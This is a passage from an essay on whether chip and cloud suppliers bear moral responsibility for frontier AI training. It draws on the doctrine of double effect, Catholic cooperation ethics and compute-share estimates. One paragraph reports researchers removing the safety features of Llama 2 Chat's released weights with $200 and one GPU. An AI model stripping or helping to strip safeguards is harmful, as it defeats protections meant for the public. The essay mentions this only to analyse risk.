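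A rival chipmaker that fills a refused order has to manufacture every chip in it, and its chips may be worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 still has advantages over Huawei's Ascend chips in software and in networking across large clusters. But Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu built a recent model with Ascend chips and can charge far less for it than American companies charge for comparable models. Huawei can evidently replace some, but not all, of what Nvidia might refuse to sell in China.

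Suppose a refused buyer could get 60% of the same computing capacity elsewhere. Nvidia's sale would then provide the other 40%, so Nvidia could not fairly say that the sale made no difference. But this calculation covers only one sale. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China built one, current suppliers would lose the control that makes their refusals effective.

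### Rented computing and published models

A cloud company that rents out computing has even more control than a company that sells chips, because it keeps the machines, bills by the hour and can cut off a customer in the middle of a job. Sastry and colleagues note that it can also get some idea of what the customer is doing without reading any private data. For instance, inference for the public needs constant internet traffic, while training mostly uses data stored on site. The cloud company therefore has less excuse than a chip manufacturer for not knowing what its customers are doing.

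In November 2026 the US government brought its controls on renting out remote access to chips closer to its controls on shipping them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. An exporter of such chips therefore has reason to ask who will use its customers' data centres.

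Published model weights, the parameters of a trained model, are much closer to the mousepox paper. Once a developer has put them online, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't take them back. People still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released, with $200 and a single GPU. They see no obvious nuclear parallel to such a release. Having the weights lets a person skip training, the most expensive stage, while someone with a bomb design still has to find uranium.

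The effects of selling AI chips can be harder to reverse than those of selling fertilizer. Forge's remark that a failure to control an artefact need not last for ever holds for fertilizer, because each bag can make only one bomb. A chipmaker can stop supplying a laboratory next year, but it can't take back a model that the laboratory trained on this year's chips and then published. If a buyer intends to release a model's weights, the chipmaker has to consider the danger before the sale, much as the mousepox team had to consider it before publication.

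## Does double effect excuse a seller who does not intend the harm?

The third premise of the general-purpose defence concerns the seller's intentions, and hardly anyone thinks that a chipmaker wants a catastrophe. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known account of why lacking a bad intention might matter. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a proportionate good, even when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine, and secular writers on war and medicine have since taken it up.

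### Self-defence and the four conditions

Aquinas held that a private person may never intend to kill, so he had to explain how killing an attacker in self-defence could be lawful. He argued in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of the *Summa Theologica*, that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. The defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But a defender who uses more violence than he needs does wrong, however good his intention.

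Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas meant this as a general principle, but later Catholic writers made it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* takes four conditions from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*. In slightly simpler words, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if:

1. the act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent;
2. the person does not intend the bad effect, and would avoid it if there were a way to get the good effect without it;
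3. the good effect comes from the act and not from the bad effect;
4. the good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

The usual illustration involves two bomber pilots. One attacks a military target, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The second pilot fails the second and third conditions, because the deaths are his means of winning. If the civilians had left town before the attack, the first pilot would still have achieved his aim, but the second would have failed.

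The doctrine does not excuse every unintended harm, though people often think it does. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer, a political philosopher who writes about war, added that people who foresee such harm must try to reduce it and accept some risk or loss to themselves in doing so.

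### Uniacke's bartender

Some writers treat dual-use problems as ordinary cases of double effect. Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, suggests that the doctrine fits any technology intended for good but with foreseeable bad consequences. He thinks judging proportion is the difficult part, and that risk assessment will give officials more practical help with it than the doctrine will.

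The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, says that dual-use dilemmas are not paradigm cases of double effect. She contrasts them with the case of a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, knowing that she will hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The harm is almost certain, and it follows directly from turning the wheel. A scientist with a dual-use problem often can't tell how probable misuse is, and any harm would come indirectly, through somebody else's decision.

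Uniacke goes on to argue that people can be accountable for what others do, so her earlier point may not excuse suppliers. She considers three cases in which a second person has a part in the harm. In one, the pedestrian is in the car's path only because someone jostled him into it. In another, she imagines refusing to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, even though they threaten to torture a hostage unless she does. In the last, she imagines taking a job as a bartender, foreseeing that however careful she is, she will almost certainly one day serve someone who then drives drunk and may injure or kill somebody.

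Uniacke thinks the bartender is the closest of the three to a dual-use case. Another person does the harm, but the bartender helps to make it possible. By contrast, the woman who defies the Gestapo gives the torturers nothing they need. Uniacke concludes that a person is accountable for what somebody else does if she provides the means or the opportunity and can reasonably foresee the other person's act at the time. She must take the harm into account when she decides what to do, and she bears some of the blame for it unless she has a justification or an excuse. Her duty to prevent the harm is also stronger than everyone's general duty to do so. If a drunk customer picks up his car keys, for example, the bartender has more reason to intervene than a stranger at the next table.

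None of this makes bartending wrong. Uniacke's two conditions determine who has to justify their conduct, and the bartender may have a good justification. Most of her customers get home safely, and she watches for those who might not. The harmless customers are part of her justification, but they would not be enough if she stopped watching.

The first condition has to be weakened before it can apply to frontier training. Drunk driving is common enough that a bartender can be nearly sure of one bad case in a long career, while a chip supplier knows only of a disputed risk. But a firm that rents out a car with worn brakes can't be sure of a crash either, and it is still responsible for the danger. If frontier training carries a serious risk, the supplier meets this weaker condition. It clearly meets the second condition, because it provides the means.

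### The shop and the cluster

One hypothetical seller is a shop that sells graphics cards to strangers. Another is a supplier that signs a contract to provide an AI laboratory with 20,000 accelerators and a team of engineers to help with its next frontier training run.

Both sellers pass the first condition, since selling processors is an ordinary, lawful act. A chapter in *Responsibility in world business* (Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen, 2004), a collection on the harmful side effects of commerce, rules out products that require immoral means of production, such as child pornography, and products that have only immoral uses, such as landmines and biological weapons, at this stage. Processors belong to neither category, and the chapter does not place weapons in general in either one.

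The second condition concerns intention, which we can test by asking, as with the two pilots, whether the plan would still succeed if the harm never happened. The shop's plan would succeed completely if none of its cards ever contributed to harm. For the supplier, the training run is distinct from a catastrophe that might result from it. If the catastrophe never happens, the supplier's plan succeeds and it keeps a good customer. But without the training there is no contract, so the supplier intends the training but not the catastrophe.

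Training is part of the supplier's plan because the supplier is paid to equip the training run, and the laboratory may order a larger cluster if the run goes well. A supplier that has also invested in the laboratory, as Nvidia reportedly has in OpenAI and Anthropic, could profit from its stake too. A bar, by contrast, gains nothing from drunk driving, because it earns as much from a customer who takes a taxi home as from one who drives. Even so, a company can earn money from a risky activity without intending the accidents, as airlines earn money from flights without intending crashes.

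A supplier can add that it would be at least as happy if the laboratory took every possible precaution. That is a fair reply if precautions would remove most of the danger, but otherwise the supplier wants something that is dangerous however carefully the laboratory does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about risky surgery. The surgeon does not intend the patient's death, but she does intend to expose him to the risk of the operation, so she can't dismiss the risk as a side effect. She is justified because the patient would be in greater danger without the surgery. A chip supplier could use the same justification only if the training made people safer overall.

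Neither seller gets its money by way of a catastrophe, so both pass the third condition. But the condition also requires the good effect to come from the act itself, and this limits the general-purpose defence. A gamer's enjoyment is an effect of selling him a card, but the games and medical scans that run on other chips are not effects of the contract with the laboratory. The supplier can count the benefits of the laboratory's model to people, including any help it gives to hospitals, as well as the income from the contract and any contribution that income makes to better chips for everyone else. That contribution may be large, but the supplier would have to show that it exists.

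The shop easily passes the fourth condition, because one more graphics card makes almost no difference to frontier training. The supplier's case depends on how to weigh an enormous harm of disputed probability, and the doctrine gives no method for calculating this. According to the encyclopedia, the Catholic writer Peter Cataldo names five factors to consider: how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close the act is to it, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. The supplier does badly on the first two, since the possible harm is immense and the laboratory can't train without accelerators. Uniacke's argument also strengthens the supplier's duty to prevent the harm. The strongest point in the supplier's favour is that the harm is far from certain, but people disagree widely about how likely it is.

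The second condition also requires a person to choose a less harmful way of achieving the same good, if there is one. Uniacke says that even the driver without brakes should sound her horn. A shop that questioned every customer about AI would annoy thousands of gamers and probably prevent no harm. The supplier, however, has a single customer and will work with it for months, so it could ask for the results of safety tests, deliver the chips in stages, or give priority to a more careful laboratory. Some of these measures may not work, but a supplier that never considered them can't say the risk was unavoidable.

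Since neither seller intends harm, intention can't explain why the supplier bears a good deal of responsibility and the shop almost none. The difference comes from how much risk each sale adds and what each seller could do about it.

### How Catholic theology judges helpers

Catholic theology has a separate set of rules for people who help others do wrong. Albino Barrera, who writes about the ethics of markets, treats these rules as the natural starting point for anyone who makes it easier for someone else to do wrong. He credits them to Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian theologian.

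Liguori distinguished formal from material cooperation. Formal cooperation "contributes to the bad will of the other" (translated in Flannery 2021, *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*) and is always sinful. Material cooperation contributes only to the bad action, which the helper does not intend. It is permissible if the helper has a good enough reason, given how grave the wrong is and how closely the help is connected to it.

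Many later writers took this to mean that help is formal only if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention. Flannery argues that Liguori was stricter. For example, Liguori thought that a servant who carried his master's love letters to a mistress cooperated formally, even if he acted only from grave fear. Similarly, in 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that fear of ill treatment or dismissal saves a servant from mortal sin when he helps his master through a window to violate a virgin.

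Flannery explains the stricter view by imagining the wrong as a scene whose meaning comes from the wrongdoer's plan. One of his examples is an abortion, which he considers wrong. A student who hands over the instruments is part of the scene, even if he disapproves and is only trying to pass his internship. A receptionist who keeps visitors out of the operating room during every procedure is outside the scene, provided he does not share the surgeon's aim. His work would make sense whatever procedure was taking place.

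By this standard, the shop is outside any scene of frontier training. The supplier's engineers are inside it, since tuning a training run makes sense only as part of that run. If frontier training were wrong, they would be cooperating formally, and no benefit elsewhere could justify their help. Delivering the chips without engineers would be harder to classify. Flannery admits that Liguori's examples are not a reliable guide. Liguori called holding a ladder for a thief an indifferent act, but he called taking even small gifts to a prostitute for a master intrinsically evil.

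Germain Grisez, in *Living a Christian Life*, gives more weight to what the helper wants. A locksmith who opens a bank's safe at gunpoint cooperates only materially, even if the robbery could not succeed without him. A police officer who ignores crimes in return for a percentage of the proceeds cooperates formally, because he needs the crimes to succeed. If frontier training is wrong, a supplier that owns shares in a laboratory that buys its chips is more like the officer than the locksmith.

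Even material cooperation can be wrong. Grisez's example is a gun-shop owner who learns that a regular customer uses guns and ammunition from the shop to carry out contract killings. An owner who keeps selling to this customer simply for profit does not intend the deaths, but Grisez thinks he is hardly justified in accepting them. It would make no difference if all the shop's other customers were hunters. The case is more extreme than a chip supplier's, since the owner knows about actual murders, but it shows that a seller of a lawful product who wants only the money can still be at fault.

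Bioethics in Brief's *Cooperation with evil* gives the example closest to a large computing contract, in which a company supplies equipment to a large hospital knowing that the staff will use it for both legitimate and immoral procedures. The company's cooperation may be justifiable, but the more it contributes to the wrong, the less reason it has to cooperate. Theologians also grade material help by how close it is to the wrong. According to *Sin, Cooperation in*, an anaesthetist at an immoral operation gives proximate help, while a nurse who prepares the instruments gives remote help. By this measure, a firm that designs a cluster for one training run is closer to the anaesthetist, and a firm that makes the cooling fans is closer to the nurse.

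These rules apply only if the person receiving help is doing something wrong. If frontier training is permissible, its suppliers are not cooperating in evil. But the developers' sincere belief that their work is good would not settle whether it is permissible. NCBC's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, a teaching text from an American Catholic bioethics centre, explains that someone can cooperate in a wrong that the main agent does not recognise as one. It adds that helpers cooperate only if they know that their act will specifically contribute to the wrong, which a shop selling to strangers does not know.

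Grisez also warns that material cooperation tends to become formal. People who help a wrongdoer often get to know him and, over time, start hoping that he succeeds. The same can happen to a supplier's engineers who work for months beside a customer's staff on a difficult project, which is another reason for the supplier not to leave it to them to judge a laboratory's precautions.

### A version for companies

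Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen wanted a form of double effect that companies could use, and they adapted it from the ethics of war. In their version, a company with legitimate aims and methods may accept harmful side effects only if it meets five requirements:

- it consults the people affected and assesses the risks, both before and during the work;
- it does not use the harm as a means to its aims;
- the harm is proportionate to those aims;
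- it takes active steps to prevent or reduce the harm;
- it has no way to achieve the aims with less harm.

The fourth requirement develops Walzer's point about the pilot. Nobody can inspect a company's intentions, but a company that spends its own money on reducing a harm gives some evidence that the harm was not part of its plan. A chapter in Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen's collection applies this to arms manufacturers, which can foresee that criminals and aggressive governments will misuse weapons and so should be the first to welcome restrictions on buyers. The chapter notes that they are not very keen on such restrictions, which would probably reduce their profits. Similarly, if a chipmaker says it regrets the risks of frontier training but opposes every restriction that might cost it sales, its regret is hard to believe.

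The editors also argue that a company is complicit if it contributes to a wrong or benefits from it, but not merely because it is nearby and keeps quiet. Amnesty International's Norwegian branch once asked Statoil, an oil company with operations in Nigeria, to support a campaign for Amina Lawal, whom a local court had sentenced to death by stoning. According to the collection, Statoil would not have been complicit if it had refused, because its business had no connection with the case. A company that supplies chips for frontier AI training could not claim the same lack of connection to that training, though a shop that sells to gamers could.

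Consultation works less well for AI chips. Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen want the harm to be justifiable to the people affected as well as to the company. An oil company can talk to the villagers whose river it might pollute, but an AI catastrophe might affect everyone, and a chip supplier can't consult everyone. Governments could speak for some people, but this would go well beyond the conversation between a company and its neighbours that the editors had in mind.

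Patricia Werhane, a business ethicist writing in the same collection, tests the revised principle on two American companies in China. Levi Strauss decided in 1993 to leave its Chinese contractors over three years, because it feared supporting a government that abused human rights. Motorola had been there since 1986 and stayed. It trained its workers, paid for rural education and argued that its example would improve how China treated people. In 1998 Levi Strauss announced that it would expand its production in China. Werhane thinks neither company could have known in advance whether its presence would do more good than harm, and that staying away had moral drawbacks too. A chip supplier faces the same uncertainty, but it may be unable to correct a mistake the way Levi Strauss could reverse its decision after five years, because it could not undo a catastrophe.

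### Objections to the doctrine

If people can describe their intentions narrowly enough, almost any harm becomes a side effect. The pilot who bombs civilians could say he needs them only to appear dead until the enemy surrenders, so their actual deaths are not part of his plan. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some harms are so close to the means that separating the two looks like a trick. A chip supplier might similarly say it intends only to deliver computing capacity, and that what the laboratory computes is a side effect.

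The philosopher Warren Quinn replied by changing the distinction. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose. The pilot does this to the civilians, even if he doesn't need them to die. A chip supplier doesn't do this to the people a catastrophe might kill, since they play no part in the supplier's plans. Quinn's distinction therefore helps excuse the supplier for the catastrophe, but the supplier can't use it to deny intending the training, which is the purpose of the contract.

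Another difficulty is that people's moral views influence what they call intentional. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who already thinks Nvidia is reckless may therefore see bad intentions where an admirer sees side effects. Asking whether the plan would succeed without the harm reduces this problem, because critics and admirers can usually agree on the answer.

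The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon denies that intention decides what is permissible in the way the doctrine requires. Suppose that two suppliers offer the same laboratory identical contracts. One chief executive hopes that the laboratory's model will cure diseases, and the other secretly hopes that it will ruin a rival country. For Scanlon, the second executive reasons badly, but her intention can't by itself make an otherwise permissible sale wrong. Whether the sale is permissible depends on other facts, such as its risks and benefits.

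A defender of the doctrine can answer that intentions affect what people do later. If the safety tests go badly, the first executive might withdraw her engineers, while the second might send more. This difference matters a lot in a contract that lasts for years. But Scanlon could accept that a bad intention is evidence of future danger and give it no further weight. His view is no more lenient towards suppliers than the doctrine, because if intention doesn't determine permissibility, good intentions can't make a dangerous sale acceptable.

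Consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their results, go further and give the distinction between intended and foreseen harm no moral weight of its own. Uniacke explains that the doctrine's supporters reply that if only the number of lives matters, it would be right to use an innocent person as a human shield whenever this saved more people than it killed. This reply is powerful in general but has little bearing on chip sales, because the supplier is not using anyone as a shield. A consequentialist and a believer in double effect would both want to know how large the risk is, what good the training will do, and whether there is a safer way to achieve that good.

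The most important criticism for suppliers comes from philosophers who care about intention but think other principles determine whether a harm is justified. They say the proportionality condition is too vague to decide anything until someone adds more specific rules. War has many such rules. Those published by the Red Cross require attackers to take all feasible precautions and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers who discuss the bomber pilots never mention the duty to warn. A chip supplier has fewer such rules to follow, and the doctrine alone doesn't specify which safety tests it should ask for or what result should make it refuse an order.

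### Lawful trade and due care

In the *Summa*, the article after the one on self-defence is about accidental killing. Aquinas reports the jurists' view that someone who causes a death while pursuing a lawful occupation is not guilty of it if he takes due care, but is guilty if he does not.

Under double effect, a chip supplier is not in the same position as someone who wants the harm, and the doctrine does not forbid a sale merely because it carries some risk of disaster. But the supplier has to find out what it reasonably can about the risk, accept some loss to reduce it, and show that the good expected from this particular sale is large enough to justify the risk. Honest trading is probably all the care anyone could ask of the shop, but the supplier of a frontier cluster has to do much more, and its duty continues while its engineers are still at work. A supplier that would never turn down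 an order, whatever it learned about the laboratory, is not taking due care, even if it sincerely hopes that nothing will go wrong.

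## How much AI chip output goes to frontier training?

The general-purpose defence depends partly on most uses of the product being benign. Testing this for AI chips requires choosing what to count. A chipmaker could count the chips it has sold, the people who use them, the money they bring in or the calculations they perform, and frontier training looks trivial by some of these measures and very large by others.

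### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion (93%), and a category called Edge Computing accounted for the remaining $8.2 billion.

Gaming is only one part of that category. When Nvidia (2026) introduced it in May, it listed PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and base stations for mobile networks. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compares eight quarters that Nvidia reported under both old and new headings, and finds that Edge Computing equals the sum of four older lines: gaming, professional visualisation, cars, and a small remainder. Games therefore bring in less than 7% of Nvidia's revenue, but the company no longer reports the exact share.

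Nvidia's gaming revenue last exceeded its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2022, when they were about $3.4 billion and $3.3 billion. In the quarter to April 2024, data centres brought in $22.6 billion and everything else $3.5 billion, according to figures that Nvidia has since recast under the new headings. Since then, sales to gamers and the other edge customers have more than doubled, and data-centre sales have almost quintupled.

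Nvidia sorts its data-centre revenue by type of customer, not by what the customer does with the chips, so the 93% can't be read as spending on frontier training. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, lists $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, meaning the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The other $47.5 billion came from specialised AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Chips that Microsoft rents to a hospital count as hyperscale, as do those it rents to an AI laboratory. The second group includes both a drug company that buys its own cluster and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI.

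Nvidia came closest to identifying a frontier developer in its annual report for the year to January 2026. It wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia did not give the amount.

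### Computing capacity

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, has tried to estimate how much computing capacity each leading developer uses, whoever owns the chips. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. For example, Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

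Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. It estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, which are these three and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half.

Epoch bases its OpenAI estimate on electricity capacity. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 chip draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of two and a half H100s. The 1.9 gigawatts would therefore have powered about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI had used only H100s, and about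 2.3 million if it had used only GB200s. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's purchases over the years followed the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, which gives about 1.7 million. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical rental prices and got almost the same result.

The number of chips running worldwide is harder to estimate. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in crates or half-built data centres. If a chip takes three months to start running after its sale, about 16 million were operational, and OpenAI's 1.7 million were 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were operational, and OpenAI's share was 14%.

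In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave separate estimates for all five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
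| SpaceXAI (xAI in the May estimates) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's operational computing if 16 million were running, but 51% if only 12 million were, so whether the five used less than half depends on how quickly data centres install their chips. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, long before any cloud company receives them.

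Some of the estimates are also uncertain. The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because Google has said only that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business. That business serves outside customers and also runs Google's own models for companies.

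These figures cover only AI chips in data centres. They exclude gamers' graphics cards, which would lower the developers' share if they were counted. The figures include every manufacturer's chips, so they are not a breakdown of Nvidia's sales. For example, Amazon's Trainium chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, and Google owns enormous numbers of TPUs.

### What the other chips do

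Epoch does not break down the remaining half or more of the world's AI computing, but it names the likely uses. One of the largest is recommender systems, the models that select which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its AI computing about equally between recommender systems and frontier AI. Recommender systems are very profitable. Meta has credited better recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos.

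Smaller developers of language models and companies that run models with published weights use another part. Other chips are used to generate images and sound, control robots or run models for biology. This remainder also includes hospitals and laboratories, which are often cited in the general-purpose defence, but none of these estimates gives their share. An advertising system that keeps people watching videos probably uses far more AI chips than medical imaging does.

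Some of the remainder also goes to frontier training. Epoch's five developers are all American, though Epoch accepts that the leading Chinese laboratories, which have less computing, are frontier developers too. It also leaves out whatever Microsoft and Amazon use for their own large models. The five developers' total therefore understates the computing held by all frontier developers, but it greatly overstates the computing used for frontier training, because these companies also use their chips to serve customers.

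### Experiments, final runs and customers

OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between inference and R&D, according to Epoch's September update. In 2024 a larger share had gone to R&D, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

If all five developers divided their computing as OpenAI did, research and development took between 19% and 26% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. If experiments took more than half of that, as in 2024, the final training runs took less than 13%, and perhaps much less. These estimates are rough because the other four developers may have divided their computing differently, and the 2024 pattern may not have held in 2025.

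A more recent but narrower source, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), reports Anthropic's own estimates for one week in July 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development computing, and research done by AI systems used about 12%. Safety research, which a chip supplier might want to count among the benign uses of its products, was a small share of research computing even at a company that has made safety a large part of its public identity.

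The line between training and inference is also less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts many problems and software adjusts the model's parameters according to which attempts succeed. Producing the attempts is inference done only for training. Developers also use finished models to write code for the next ones, and may train new models on conversations with customers.

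In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job their chips run and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking them. They sort jobs into serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and other research. They count generating training data as capabilities work, along with any inference that supports capabilities work, but admit that many cases are hard to classify. Anthropic has also proposed publishing how it allocates its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A supplier that wanted to know what its largest customers did with its chips could ask them for the same figures.

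### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

A single final training run uses a small share of the world's computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on H100s. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common choice for training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose they reach 40% of this speed, or about 396 trillion operations per second. In a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, each chip would perform about 1.25 × 10²² operations. The run would therefore take about 8,000 chip-years, or just under five months on a cluster of 20,000 H100s.

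Sixteen million H100-equivalents provide 16 million chip-years of computing in a year, and the run's 8,000 chip-years are 0.05% of that. If all of those chips could work on it together, the run would take less than four and a half hours. One hundred such runs would use 5% of a year's computing.

Some of the most capable models needed less than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, could still have used more, since the disclosure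 covers only "most" models.

Other developers may also use more training compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He warned that a law covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable ones, and said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

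If Anthropic had trained ten models in a year using 10²⁶ operations each, the final training runs would have used about 7% of the computing capacity that Epoch estimates the company had at the end of 2025. A chip supplier could use this figure to argue that even its most worrying customers use little of their computing capacity for frontier training.

That argument leaves out most of the work behind a model. A developer uses chips to try out many training methods, data mixtures and model designs, and abandons most of them. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms rather than more computing, but researchers need chips to find out which algorithms are better. The final run may therefore need less computing partly because the developer used so much in earlier experiments.

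Inference also supports training by bringing in revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's Epoch analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. Investors also fund frontier training, but few would do so for long if the models had no paying users.

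Experiments serve only to improve models, so a supplier has no good reason to leave them out when it estimates how much its chips contribute to frontier AI. But counting all inference as frontier training would go too far, since answering a customer's question doesn't train anything.

### How the share could grow

Epoch's estimates describe the end of 2025, after a year in which the world's stock of AI computing tripled and OpenAI's quadrupled. Because OpenAI grew faster than the world, its share of new chips was larger than its share of the total, and the share of new chips is more relevant to a supplier deciding whether to fill next year's orders. If the operational stock tripled to 16 million H100-equivalents, it grew by about 10.7 million, and OpenAI's capacity grew by about 1.36 million. OpenAI therefore took about 13% of the additional capacity, compared with 11% of the total.

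Epoch gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start out using 20% of the world's AI computing, and their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching about 27% after one year, 47% after three, and 80% within five.

Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and its growth could not continue for much longer, since nobody can use more than 100% of the world's chips. Long contracts already commit much of the capacity to other customers. But recent spending is at least consistent with the first few years of the illustration. According to You, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar buys more computing as chips improve.

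Some of the growth may come from chips moving between frontier developers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal raises the share of the top two developers without changing the share of the top five.

If the leading developers came to use most of the world's AI chips, manufacturers would have to greatly increase production for those developers to keep growing at the same speed. Epoch estimates that quadrupling the developers' capacity every year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Chip suppliers would have more influence over the pace of frontier AI, and less of their output would go to other customers.

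### Which counts help suppliers

Counting chips or users gives the most support to suppliers' claim that their products have mostly benign uses, because frontier developers are a tiny minority next to the hundreds of millions of GPUs and gamers that Huang cites. But counting chips gives a gaming graphics card the same weight as a data-centre processor many times as powerful, and counting users gives OpenAI the same weight as a single gamer.

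The share of computing that goes to final training runs also supports the suppliers' case, especially since Kaplan's disclosure. It shows that most AI chip time is not spent training the next frontier model, but it greatly understates how much suppliers contribute to that model.

Gamers now account for less than 7% of Nvidia's sales. This supports the critics, because it undermines any suggestion that data-centre chips are a sideline of a games business. However, it doesn't show how much of the remaining revenue involves frontier training. The five developers' total of 38–51% also supports the critics, though it includes a great deal of ordinary work for customers.

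The best single measure is the share of computing that frontier developers use for research and development, including experiments and final training runs. On the rough assumptions above, this was about a fifth to a quarter of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. Most AI computing was therefore used for other things, as the general-purpose defence requires, though whether that excuses anyone is a separate question. But a use that takes a fifth of the world's AI chips is one of the industry's main markets, and a supplier can't plausibly describe it as an unusual use by a few customers.

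## Does hardware built for AI training still count as general-purpose?

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the current boom in AI. Nvidia hadn't designed the cards for AI, so it could truthfully call AI training one use among many. Google has since announced a chip that it designed for training, and says up to a million of them can work on one job. A company that designs a product for a particular use can hardly claim that its customers came up with that use.

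### From graphics card to rack

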